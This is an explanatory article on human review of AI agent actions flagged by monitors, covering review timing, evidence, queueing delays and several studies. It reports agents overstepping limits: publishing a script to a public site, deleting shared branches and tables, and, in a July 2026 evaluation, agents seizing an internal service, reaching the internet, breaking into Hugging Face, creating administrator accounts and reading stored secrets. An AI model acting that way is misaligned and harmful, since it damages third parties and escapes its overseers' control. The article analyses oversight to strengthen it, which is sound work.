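# Human review of flagged AI agent actions: the limits set by speed and by unclear policy

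## How an agent's action is flagged and passed to a person

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which does harm only when somebody acts on it, an agent's mistaken command takes effect as soon as it runs. Many developers therefore use a monitor, which is software that watches the agent's actions and flags the suspect ones. A human reviewer then decides whether to allow or stop each flagged action. This works best when the reviewer can judge the flag quickly and the action clearly breaks a stated policy.

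Reviewing flagged actions is a narrow form of human oversight. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as a human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to sufficiently mitigate risks. When an automated monitor raises the flags, software does most of the monitoring, while intervening remains the person's job. The reviewer never sees an action that the monitor misses.

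### From the agent's command to the reviewer's decision

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to fulfil it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about the product's automated safety check, adapts several examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Two of them differ in a way that is important for a reviewer.

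In the Gist case, an agent wrote a command to share a script for debugging through GitHub Gist, a public code-sharing site. In the branch case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and programmers usually keep branches both on their own machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the names of those it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them.

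The deletion starts as a proposal. A language model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the command to run, and an ordinary program then executes the call. A person can review the call before it runs only because producing it and executing it are separate steps.

The product next checks the action against fixed rules. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an action that matches one of the user's own allow, ask or deny rules resolves immediately, with a few exceptions for especially sensitive files. File reads and edits inside the project folder also proceed without further checks. A command that deletes branches on a shared server isn't exempt, so it goes to the monitor.

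The monitor in auto mode is a second language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own prose nor the output of the tools. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision. A first stage answers with a single yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. Only if it flags the action does a second stage go through the same material with written-out reasoning. (Other monitors produce a number, and the operator then chooses the score above which an action counts as suspect.)

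In auto mode, a flagged action goes to the second stage, where a model decides in place of a person. If the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can also open a list of recent denials and retry one by hand, and an "ask" rule sends matching actions straight to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that auto mode has been the standard setting for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans since 14 August 2026. Before that, Claude Code by default asked the user before running commands or changing files, which invites approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more requests.

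Once the flag arrives, the reviewer has to work out what the command would do, whether the user asked for it and whether any policy forbids it. If the reviewer approves the command, the program runs it. Otherwise, the program returns the denial to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. If nobody is at the keyboard and there is no other way to get approval, the program doesn't run the command and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

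A rule can settle the Gist case. Anthropic's default rules block sending data to a service that the user never specified. By August 2026, the company had also put data exfiltration, which is sending code or secrets somewhere external, into a category that the automated check is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic reports a later, similar incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic's stated reason for blocking the Gist was only that the user *may* consider the script confidential. The rule can be applied without settling whether the user does, because the destination and the lack of any instruction to publish there are enough to block the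 action.

The branch case depends on what the user meant. The command is destructive and, according to Anthropic's description, irreversible, but it is correct if the user meant the branches on the server rather than the local ones. A rule against all deletions on the server would block the command even when the user wanted it. The reviewer needs to know what the user has permitted, expressly or by implication, and cannot tell from a four-word instruction. This makes the branch flag ambiguous, whereas the Gist flag shows a clear violation because a stated rule forbids the action and the flag contains enough facts to recognise it.

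### Before, during or after the action

In both cases the action waited for the verdict. This is holding review, and the agent has to wait too. In non-holding review, the agent continues while the reviewer looks at the flag, so a refusal can stop the next steps but perhaps not the flagged action. Audit after the event begins once the work is finished. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an audit system at OpenAI, where a monitor examines the sessions of internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their completion, assigns each a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI may later add checks before the action. If the branch deletion had gone through a system like that audit, the reviewer would have learned of it after the branches were gone, but could still have restored whatever was recoverable and changed the rules for the next session.

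Lawyers make similar distinctions. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden distinguishes between human approval of an AI system's output ("human in the loop"), monitoring with the possibility to intervene ("human on the loop"), and human examination of an output after somebody has contested it. Approval corresponds to holding review. Monitoring is closest to non-holding review, although a person "on the loop" may watch the system directly instead of waiting for a flag.

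### Catches, misses and false alarms

Whatever the timing, a check on an action can end in four ways.

| | The action is harmful or forbidden | The action is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The check stops it | Catch | False alarm |
| The check lets it through | Miss | Correct pass |

The miss rate is misses divided by all harmful or forbidden actions (misses plus catches). The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all acceptable actions (false alarms plus correct passes). For a monitor that only flags, "stops" in the table means "flags".

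Reducing false alarms tends to increase misses, as Anthropic's figures for auto mode illustrate. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and both stages together had a rate of 0.4%. If nearly all of those calls were acceptable, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, however, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, letting 39 more attempts through. These counts come from different test sets, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how often real agents attempt to send data out and how much harm a single leak does.

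A human reviewer behind the monitor enters the same arithmetic. Let m be the monitor's miss rate and r the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the reviewer nevertheless lets through. The miss rate of the whole arrangement is then

m + (1 − m) × r.

If f is the monitor's false-alarm rate and g is the share of wrongly flagged actions that the reviewer refuses, the monitor and reviewer together block a share f × g of acceptable actions. Because the reviewer can only release flagged actions, adding one can never lower the miss rate below that of a monitor that blocks everything it flags. The reason to use a person instead of an automatic block is to release acceptable actions without releasing many unacceptable ones. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the result is close to having no check at all.

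### Which actions call for review

Review takes time and money, and some agents need more of it than others. The best-known attempt to say how much is Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), written by contributors from universities, companies and civil society. It covers automated monitoring that flags anomalies as they occur, then either halts the agent or escalates to a person. Three factors determine how robust this monitoring has to be.

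Stakes are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive personal data or can alter critical code, and low for one that schedules meetings or summarises text. Reversibility is how easily an action can be undone. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and keeps a memory across sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed workflow. Because no single control catches everything, the authors want layers of control before an action, during it and across steps. They also warn that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who use it or miss critical failures.

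The framework gives much the same result for both cases from Anthropic, because publishing a script and deleting shared branches are both hard to undo and both come from an agent with wide freedom to choose its tools. It is a good guide to where a check is worth having, but it does not distinguish flags that a reviewer can settle by reading them from those that require asking someone else.

The law leaves a similar gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). This includes being able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and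 to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I.

### Four premises

The claim that a reviewer's judgement prevents the harm of a flagged action rests on four premises:

1. Timing: the decision can take effect before the harm.
2. Availability: a reviewer is free to take up the flag in time.
3. Attention: the reviewer pays attention to it.
4. Clarity: the facts and the policy settle the verdict.

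The reviewer stops a flagged harmful action only if all four premises hold, so moderate weakness in each adds up. Let p₁ to p₄ be the probability that each premise holds, given that those before it hold. The reviewer then stops a share p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ of the harmful actions that the monitor has flagged. If all four probabilities are 0.9, a value invented for illustration, that share is about 66%. If the monitor also misses one harmful action in ten, the whole system lets through about 41% of harmful actions, even though each part fails only a tenth of the time.

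Harm can be avoided even when a premise is false. A reviewer who refuses every request unread stops all the harmful ones, and so does a program that treats an unanswered flag as a refusal. But every acceptable action that was flagged is then blocked too, as a false alarm, and the person's judgement plays no part in the result.

Langer and colleagues arrive at a similar list by another route. They hold that effective oversight depends on causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is roughly the timing premise. Epistemic access, which is whether the overseer can know the relevant facts, covers much of the clarity premise. Self-control and intentions bear on attention. Availability is not one of their conditions, though they list time and resources among the circumstances that support oversight. That may be enough for a person who watches one system, but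 availability needs its own premise when a reviewer has a queue of flags from many agents.

A quick decision is more likely to come before the harm, and it frees the reviewer for the next flag. To judge the action clearly, the reviewer also needs a record of what happened and an understanding of what the user intended, and either can be missing. Partnership on AI found in a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records that companies need for monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that its automated check may let risky actions pass when the user's intent is ambiguous or the context is incomplete. A human reviewer who sees only the same flag lacks the same information.

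Clarity also affects review time, the time from opening a flag to deciding on it. Review is short in the Gist case because the reviewer reads the destination, sees that the user never named it, and refuses. For the branch deletion, the reviewer has to find out which branches the pattern matches, whether colleagues still work on them, and what "old" was supposed to mean. Only the user can answer the last question, so if the reviewer is someone else, such as a member of a security team, the flag stays open until the user replies. In holding review, the agent also waits until then.

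## Whether a reviewer can decide before the harm is done

In non-holding review the agent carries on while the reviewer decides, so the timing premise holds only if the whole response is faster than the harm. The monitor has to detect the action, the flag has to wait for a free reviewer, the reviewer has to read it and decide, and the software has to enforce the decision by halting the agent or cancelling what it started. As a condition:

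detection + waiting + review time + enforcement < time to harm.

The time to harm runs from the start of the action to the moment when nobody can prevent or undo its damage.

Suppose, as an invented example, that detecting an action takes 5 seconds, the flag waits 4 minutes for a reviewer, the review takes 90 seconds and enforcing the decision takes 5 seconds. The total is 5 minutes 40 seconds. A refusal would then stop a payment that settles in an hour, with 54 minutes to spare, but would come too late for a deletion that finishes in 30 seconds. Even with no wait, the other steps would take 100 seconds. To stop the deletion, the reviewer would have to start immediately and decide in under 20 seconds.

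Waiting accounts for 240 of the 340 seconds in this example. Halving the review time saves 45 seconds, whereas having somebody free when the flag arrives saves four minutes. (The two are connected, since a flag mostly waits because the reviewer is busy with other flags.)

Delays also vary from flag to flag. If the payment is flagged at night and nobody looks at it for five hours, it settles before review. The probability that the timing premise holds is the share of flagged harmful actions for which the total delay is shorter than the deadline. A median response time of under six minutes is a poor guide to that share if a tenth of the flags wait until morning. If the check runs late, the deadline can also pass before a person is involved. OpenAI's audit of coding sessions happens after they finish, so it cannot stop anything that takes effect during a session, however quickly the reviewers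 read.

Other harms build up gradually and have no single deadline. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A response of 5 minutes 40 seconds would have shortened that exposure by about 95%, but it could not have undone any copying in the first minutes. Srikumar and Nguyen do not break down the two hours, so it is unclear whether the time went to detection, waiting or review.

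### Holding the action, or undoing it

Holding review removes the deadline for the action it holds. The 30-second deletion cannot begin until the reviewer approves it, however long the decision takes. But holding review also causes delay, mostly to acceptable actions. Suppose a person had to clear every false alarm in Anthropic's test of auto mode, and an agent stood idle for 5 minutes 40 seconds each time. The agents would lose about 80 hours to the roughly 850 false alarms of the first stage alone, but just under 4 hours to the 40 or so that remain after both stages.

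Even when a flagged action is held for review, the reviewer may have to decide before a deadline, because some operators may let the action proceed if no one responds within a set time. Waiting can also cause harm, such as when the agent is repairing a failed service or has to make a payment by noon. A hold stops only the flagged action, so the agent's earlier actions and the actions of other agents continue to take effect.

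Reversibility also lengthens the time to harm. If a deleted branch stays recoverable for 30 days, the reviewer has almost 30 days to notice the mistake instead of 30 seconds. A reviewer too slow to stop the deletion can still reverse it, which is one reason Partnership on AI gives weight to reversibility. But the undo has to reverse every effect of the action, and somebody has to realise that it is needed.

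In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems including YoloFS, which lets a coding agent run a command, shows it a summary of the files that changed, and leaves it to undo any damage. On 102 tasks in which a requested tool also destroyed a file, the agent undid changes in 66 runs, and 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. When the agent did undo changes, this worked well for deleted and overwritten files.

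Wu and colleagues' second set of 682 tasks included leaked credentials. Harm remained in 21.2% of these tasks with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. They explain that nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it. The gap is only about ten tasks, from single runs in different software, so it is weak evidence that YoloFS made matters worse. But the result suggests that an undo limited to files gives little protection against a leak.

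### What makes an action quick to judge

A reviewer can approve anything in two seconds without reading it. A quick review is reliable only if a careful reviewer could judge the action correctly in that time, which depends more on the action and the evidence than on how much the reviewer hurries. It also has little to do with how quickly the harm happens. An agent can publish a script in a moment, but a reviewer can see just as quickly that the user never named the destination. A bank's agent that takes on new clients may work through a case over several days, yet a flag on its work can be slow to settle because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, the reviewer needs domain expertise to determine whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

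A reviewer can decide faster when the evidence is short, when it shows the action's consequences so that the reviewer does not have to work them out from the command, and when the verdict depends on little history. If the consequences stay unclear, the flag becomes ambiguous.

The text of a shell command, a typed instruction to a computer's operating system, often doesn't show what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project folder lists what to delete. In one project the file lists only temporary output, but in another it lists the source code and its entire history. The command is identical in both, so a reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell a routine clean-up from the loss of the project.

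Their system, Caper, lets a reviewer see a command's effects instead of guessing them. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works, runs the command there without network access, and withholds the output from the agent. Software then condenses the raw record of the run into a short report of files changed, connections attempted, and protected files read. An automated reviewer compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. This is still holding review, even though the command has already run, because its changes can be undone and nothing has left the environment.

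The report had a median size of 0.9 KB, against 62.5 KB for the raw record. At six characters to a word, that is roughly 150 words instead of 10,000 words of system calls.

One case shows what the short version can reveal. A user asked an agent to run a database migration, an update to the database's structure, and gave the exact command. When the agent proposed that command, Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, and the project's migration routine also deleted three tables of data. Under Caper, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB with no backup. The automated reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. A person checking whether the user had authorised the command would have found that the user had asked for it word for word, but neither the request nor the command mentioned the harmful part, deleting the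 tables.

To measure the value of the report, Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command set off. Without the report, the automated reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the reviewer instead predicted the effects from the command and the files, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked acceptable work because the consequences were uncertain, and only seeing them removed the uncertainty.

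A model made all of these decisions, so the experiment does not show that people decide better or faster with such a report. The automated reviewer's own speed barely changed, with a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it. For a weaker model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Short evidence may lead a less capable judge to approve more actions, both safe and harmful, and a hurried person could plausibly do the same.

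### Whether better evidence makes people faster

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The researchers, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and leaves a trace of its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

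In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find, and only three of the participants noticed. The trace recorded the agent's actions, but participants found it long and repetitive, and an estimate looked much like any other step.

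The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants recognised 65%, but they spent about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for the flowchart. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the process is quick to read, but it can leave out the step that went wrong.

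For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that showed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants used both the original interface and the new one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser freely. The table combines the figures Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published with counts calculated from their averages.

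| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors 41 seconds faster but did not find more errors. The slight rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original interface. Those who missed an error became more confident that the agent was right. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. They had based the handmade annotations on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also received a tick.

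With only twelve participants, none of these differences is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. The participants were also judging answers to questions after the agent had finished, with no harmful action under way. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a clearer display improves both speed and accuracy. In the invented example, cutting 41 seconds from the review time brings the response down to just under five minutes, which is still soon enough to stop the payment but too late to stop the deletion. If reviewers still approve nearly half of the bad actions, the faster response prevents few of them.

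### Checking during a long task

A reviewer who looks only at the end of a long task has the most steps to reconstruct. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied agents that stop at chosen points during a task and ask the user to confirm the work so far. They first watched eight people use existing agents and found a common routine in which the user checks the result, searches back through the steps for the first error, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest.

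Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for this routine. If each step is correct with probability p, the first error after the last checkpoint falls on step m with probability

p^(m−1) × (1 − p).

If the error is on step m of an interval of k steps, the user has to inspect m steps and the agent has to redo k − m + 1. More checkpoints interrupt the user more often, but they keep k small. In the researchers' shopping task, which has eight steps that each take 20 seconds to redo, an error on the first step takes 160 seconds to fix if the user finds it at the end. A checkpoint after the fourth step reduces that to 80 seconds. An error on the eighth step takes 20 seconds to fix with or without the earlier checkpoint, which in that case only adds an interruption.

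The researchers then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each participant did shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks with a simulated agent, once with checkpoints chosen by the model and once with a single check at the end. Each step had a set chance of being correct, between 87.5% and 93%, so an agent would complete about a third of the tasks without error. Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The average confirmation took 38% less time, because participants had to check only the latest steps.

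That last figure is the most relevant to a reviewer's speed, and it supports the idea that reviewers judge more quickly when there is less history. But Zhou and colleagues measured time, and every error in their tasks could be repaired by repeating the step. Their model also assumes that users can tell at a checkpoint whether the agent has made an error. In the preliminary sessions with real agents, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, though two of those were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the choice was wrong.

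If the agent rarely gets payments wrong, the schedule that saves the most time could put no checkpoint before a payment. The researchers suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. A checkpoint prevents harm best when it comes just before an irreversible step.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In all the experiments, the reviewer has evidence to examine from the start. OpenAI's staff had nothing to review for most of an intrusion in July 2026, when agents the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published afterwards.

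| Date in 2026 | The agents' activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
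| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service fail | A second alert led responders to the takeover. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Cybersecurity evaluations had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not yet know of the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained further access inside OpenAI | A third alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, on 20 July, to connect its agents with Hugging Face |

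OpenAI did not detect the intrusion while it was happening. The company says it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and the alert concerned its own infrastructure. Faster review would therefore have changed nothing between 11 and 13 July. If the activity had been flagged promptly, a reviewer would have had time to decide. By OpenAI's account, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. The 5 minutes 40 seconds in the invented example would have fit well within that period.

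Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security signals and that a correlation between several of them exposed the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' entry into production to 11 July and the end of their access to 13 July. The disclosure does not give the hour of detection, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before the first flag and how much passed while people responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, so a delay in reading alerts may have been part of the problem, but the company does not say that any signal went unread.

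The agents' speed also affects enforcement. A later timeline from Hugging Face covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July, 02:28 UTC, and 13 July, 14:14 UTC, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, about fifteen more actions would follow during a response of 5 minutes 40 seconds. Refusing a single action would achieve little, so the reviewer would need a way to halt all the agents involved.

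Halting the agents also took longer than the 5 seconds in the example. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Replacing a secret can prevent further use of it, but cannot undo what an agent has already done with it.

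In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the automated reviewer from its coding product on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, so it was likely technically possible to raise the flags that were missing. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise across ordinary evaluations, where probing computer systems is the assigned task.

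The alert of 27 June, by contrast, reached people in time. It came 11 days before the agents reached the internet in July and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The responders investigated, identified the source correctly and let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is less certain that stopping that one run would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but agents were back on the internet three days later.

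## What happens when flags arrive faster than they can be reviewed

A reviewer who decides quickly can still be too late if the flag has waited in a queue. In the invented example of the payment and the deletion, that wait took up 4 minutes of the total 5 minutes 40 seconds. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why such waits occur and why a few more flags an hour can make them much longer.

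### One reviewer, one queue

In a simple model, one reviewer takes flags in order of arrival. An average of λ (lambda) flags arrive per minute, and each takes an average of s minutes to review. Utilisation, the share of the reviewer's working time that the flags require, is then ρ (rho) = λ × s.

The simplest model assumes that flags arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means that short reviews are common, long ones are rare, and the time already spent on a flag doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

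Let T be the mean time from a flag's arrival to the decision, and L the average number of flags in the system, including the one under review. A new flag finds L flags ahead of it on average. Each of those takes another s to finish, and the new flag then takes s itself:

T = L × s + s.

By Little's law, a general result about stable queues, L equals λ × T. Substituting this gives T = ρT + s, and therefore

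T = s / (1 − ρ).

A reviewer who takes an average of 2 minutes per flag can handle at most 30 flags an hour. The table shows what happens as arrivals approach that limit.

| Flags per hour | Utilisation | Average number of flags ahead | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 | 60 minutes |

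At 27 flags an hour, the reviewer is still idle for a tenth of the day, but one more flag an hour would add 10 minutes to the average time between a flag and its decision. At 15 flags an hour, one more would add 17 seconds. In holding review, the agent is idle until the decision is made, so each hour at 28 flags instead of 27 adds 2 minutes of work for the reviewer and 300 minutes of waiting for the agents. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) includes both in its model of human review, as a fixed charge for labour and a charge for delay that rises at least in proportion to queue length.

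Waits for airport runways show the same steep rise. *Queueing Systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Odoni, 2006), gives the example of a runway that can handle 48 aircraft an hour. A 1% rise in demand lengthens the mean wait by about 3% if demand starts at 30 aircraft an hour, and by about 19% if it starts at 45.

Faster review helps most when the reviewer is busy. At 27 flags an hour, cutting the mean review time from 2 minutes to 1 minute 45 seconds reduces the mean time to a decision from 20 minutes to about 8. The earlier example assumed a fixed four-minute wait, so halving the review time saved only 45 seconds. In a real queue, the wait would have shrunk too.

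In the model, the share of flags that take longer than t to decide is e^(−t/T), where T is the average delay. If the harm occurs 10 minutes after the flag, about 8% of decisions come too late when 15 flags arrive per hour, and about 61% when 27 do.

When flags arrive faster than they can be reviewed, the queue keeps growing and never settles around an average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, tracks the backlog in hours of work. The new backlog is the old one plus the review time that new flags need, minus the review time available, with a minimum of zero. At 40 flags an hour, a reviewer with 60 minutes available receives 80 minutes of work every hour, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes, or 10 flags. After an eight-hour shift, 80 flags are waiting, and the last will wait 2 hours 40 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 15 an hour, a reviewer who keeps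 working needs another 5 hours 20 minutes to catch up.

### How a few ambiguous flags delay the rest

Ambiguous flags make review times more uneven than the simple model assumes. Suppose 15 flags arrive each hour. Nine in ten are clear and take exactly 1 minute, and one in ten is ambiguous and takes 20. The mean review time is 2.9 minutes and utilisation is 72.5%, which looks comfortable. The mean wait before review begins is

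W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

S is the time it takes to review one flag, and E[S²] is the average of S². With E[S²] = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 20² = 40.9 and λ = 0.25 flags per minute, the wait is 0.25 × 40.9 / (2 × 0.275), or about 18.6 minutes. If every flag took exactly 2.9 minutes, the reviewer would be just as busy, but the wait would be 3.8 minutes.

The square appears because more flags arrive during a long review than a short one, and each of them also waits longer for it to end. The reviewer spends half the working day on ambiguous flags, and when a new flag arrives during one of those reviews, 10 minutes of it remain on average. Another 22.5% of the day goes to clear flags, with an average of half a minute remaining. Averaged over the day, a new flag waits 5.1 minutes for the reviewer to finish the current one. The flags already in line multiply that wait by 1/(1 − ρ), which is about 3.6.

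Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the same formula to people who check AI-generated work. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI assistance it takes half an hour to check, but 15% of tasks come back later for lengthy repairs, so the average is 51 minutes. When tasks arrive at a rate of one every two hours, the assisted tasks take up less of the team's time but wait longer in the queue, about 42 minutes against 33. The parameters are invented, but the example suggests that shortening reviews can lengthen the queue if hasty verdicts have to be reopened later.

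In this example, the wait also depends heavily on the share of ambiguous flags. If a clearer policy turned half of them into 1-minute decisions, the wait would fall from 18.6 minutes to about 5. If the ambiguous share rose from 10% to 15%, the wait would exceed three hours, and at about 16% the reviewer could no longer keep up. Vaguer rules can therefore overload a reviewer even if the number of flags stays the same.

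All this assumes that an ambiguous flag occupies the reviewer for the full 20 minutes. If the reviewer spends most of that time waiting for the user's reply, they can work on other flags while they wait, and only the ambiguous one is late.

### Who goes first

A reviewer who can tell clear flags from ambiguous ones at a glance can take the clear ones first. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, another set of lecture notes, derives the waits. Let R be the 5.1 minutes that a new flag waits for the current review to end, and ρ₁ the share of the reviewer's time that clear flags require, 0.225. Then

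wait of a clear flag = R / (1 − ρ₁) ≈ 6.6 minutes,

wait of an ambiguous flag = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) ≈ 24 minutes.

A clear flag now waits for an ambiguous one only if the reviewer has already opened it. An ambiguous flag waits for everything ahead of it and for any clear flags that arrive while it waits. The average wait over all flags falls from 18.6 minutes to 8.3, but ambiguous flags wait longer than before. Under Kleinrock's conservation law, if each group's wait is weighted by the share of the reviewer's time that group requires, the sum is the same for any order of service, so shortening one group's wait has to lengthen another's.

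Reviewing clear flags first is best if a minute of delay does the same harm for every flag. Odoni's general rule is to rank flags by the harm from a minute's delay divided by the mean review time. An ambiguous flag here takes 20 times as long to review as a clear one, so it should go first only if delaying it does more than 20 times as much harm per minute. That could easily be true when an ambiguous action in non-holding review is about to destroy data and the clear flags concern agents that are safely on hold.

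If the reviewer also puts an ambiguous flag aside whenever a clear one arrives, clear flags wait only about 9 seconds, but an ambiguous flag takes about 50 minutes from arrival to decision instead of 44. This assumes the reviewer can resume exactly where they left off, which is optimistic for a case that requires reading several files.

If one reviewer handles only clear flags and another handles only ambiguous ones, clear flags wait the same 9 seconds without interruptions, and ambiguous flags wait about 10 minutes. Much of that gain comes from having a second reviewer. If both reviewers took flags from one shared queue, every flag would wait around a minute, according to a standard approximation.

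Sorting flags doesn't give the reviewer more time. Suppose the ambiguous share doubles to 20%, and the reviewer still takes clear flags first but finishes any review already under way. Clear flags then wait about 10 minutes. Three ambiguous flags arrive each hour, but the reviewer has time for only 2.4, so their backlog grows without limit. An operator who measured only the typical wait might not notice, because the clear flags, which make up four in five, still receive decisions.

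### Bursts

The calculations so far assume that flags arrive independently. Agents often break this assumption, because many may run into the same obstacle at once, or one may repeat a blocked action in slightly different forms. In the simple model with 15 flags an hour and 2-minute reviews, the mean time to a decision rises from 4 minutes to 22 if the flags arrive ten at a time, although the reviewer is still idle half the time. Odoni gives a general upper limit for the wait in a single queue, in which variation in the gaps between arrivals and variation in service times have equal weight.

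Part of the remedy is to group related actions into one flag. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are units of running software on a computing cluster. If a monitor had raised a separate flag for each pod, a reviewer taking 2 minutes per flag would have needed about 67 hours. A single flag for the whole operation would have required one decision and shown the reviewer how many pods the agent was targeting, which a flag for one pod would not.

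### How many agents one reviewer can supervise

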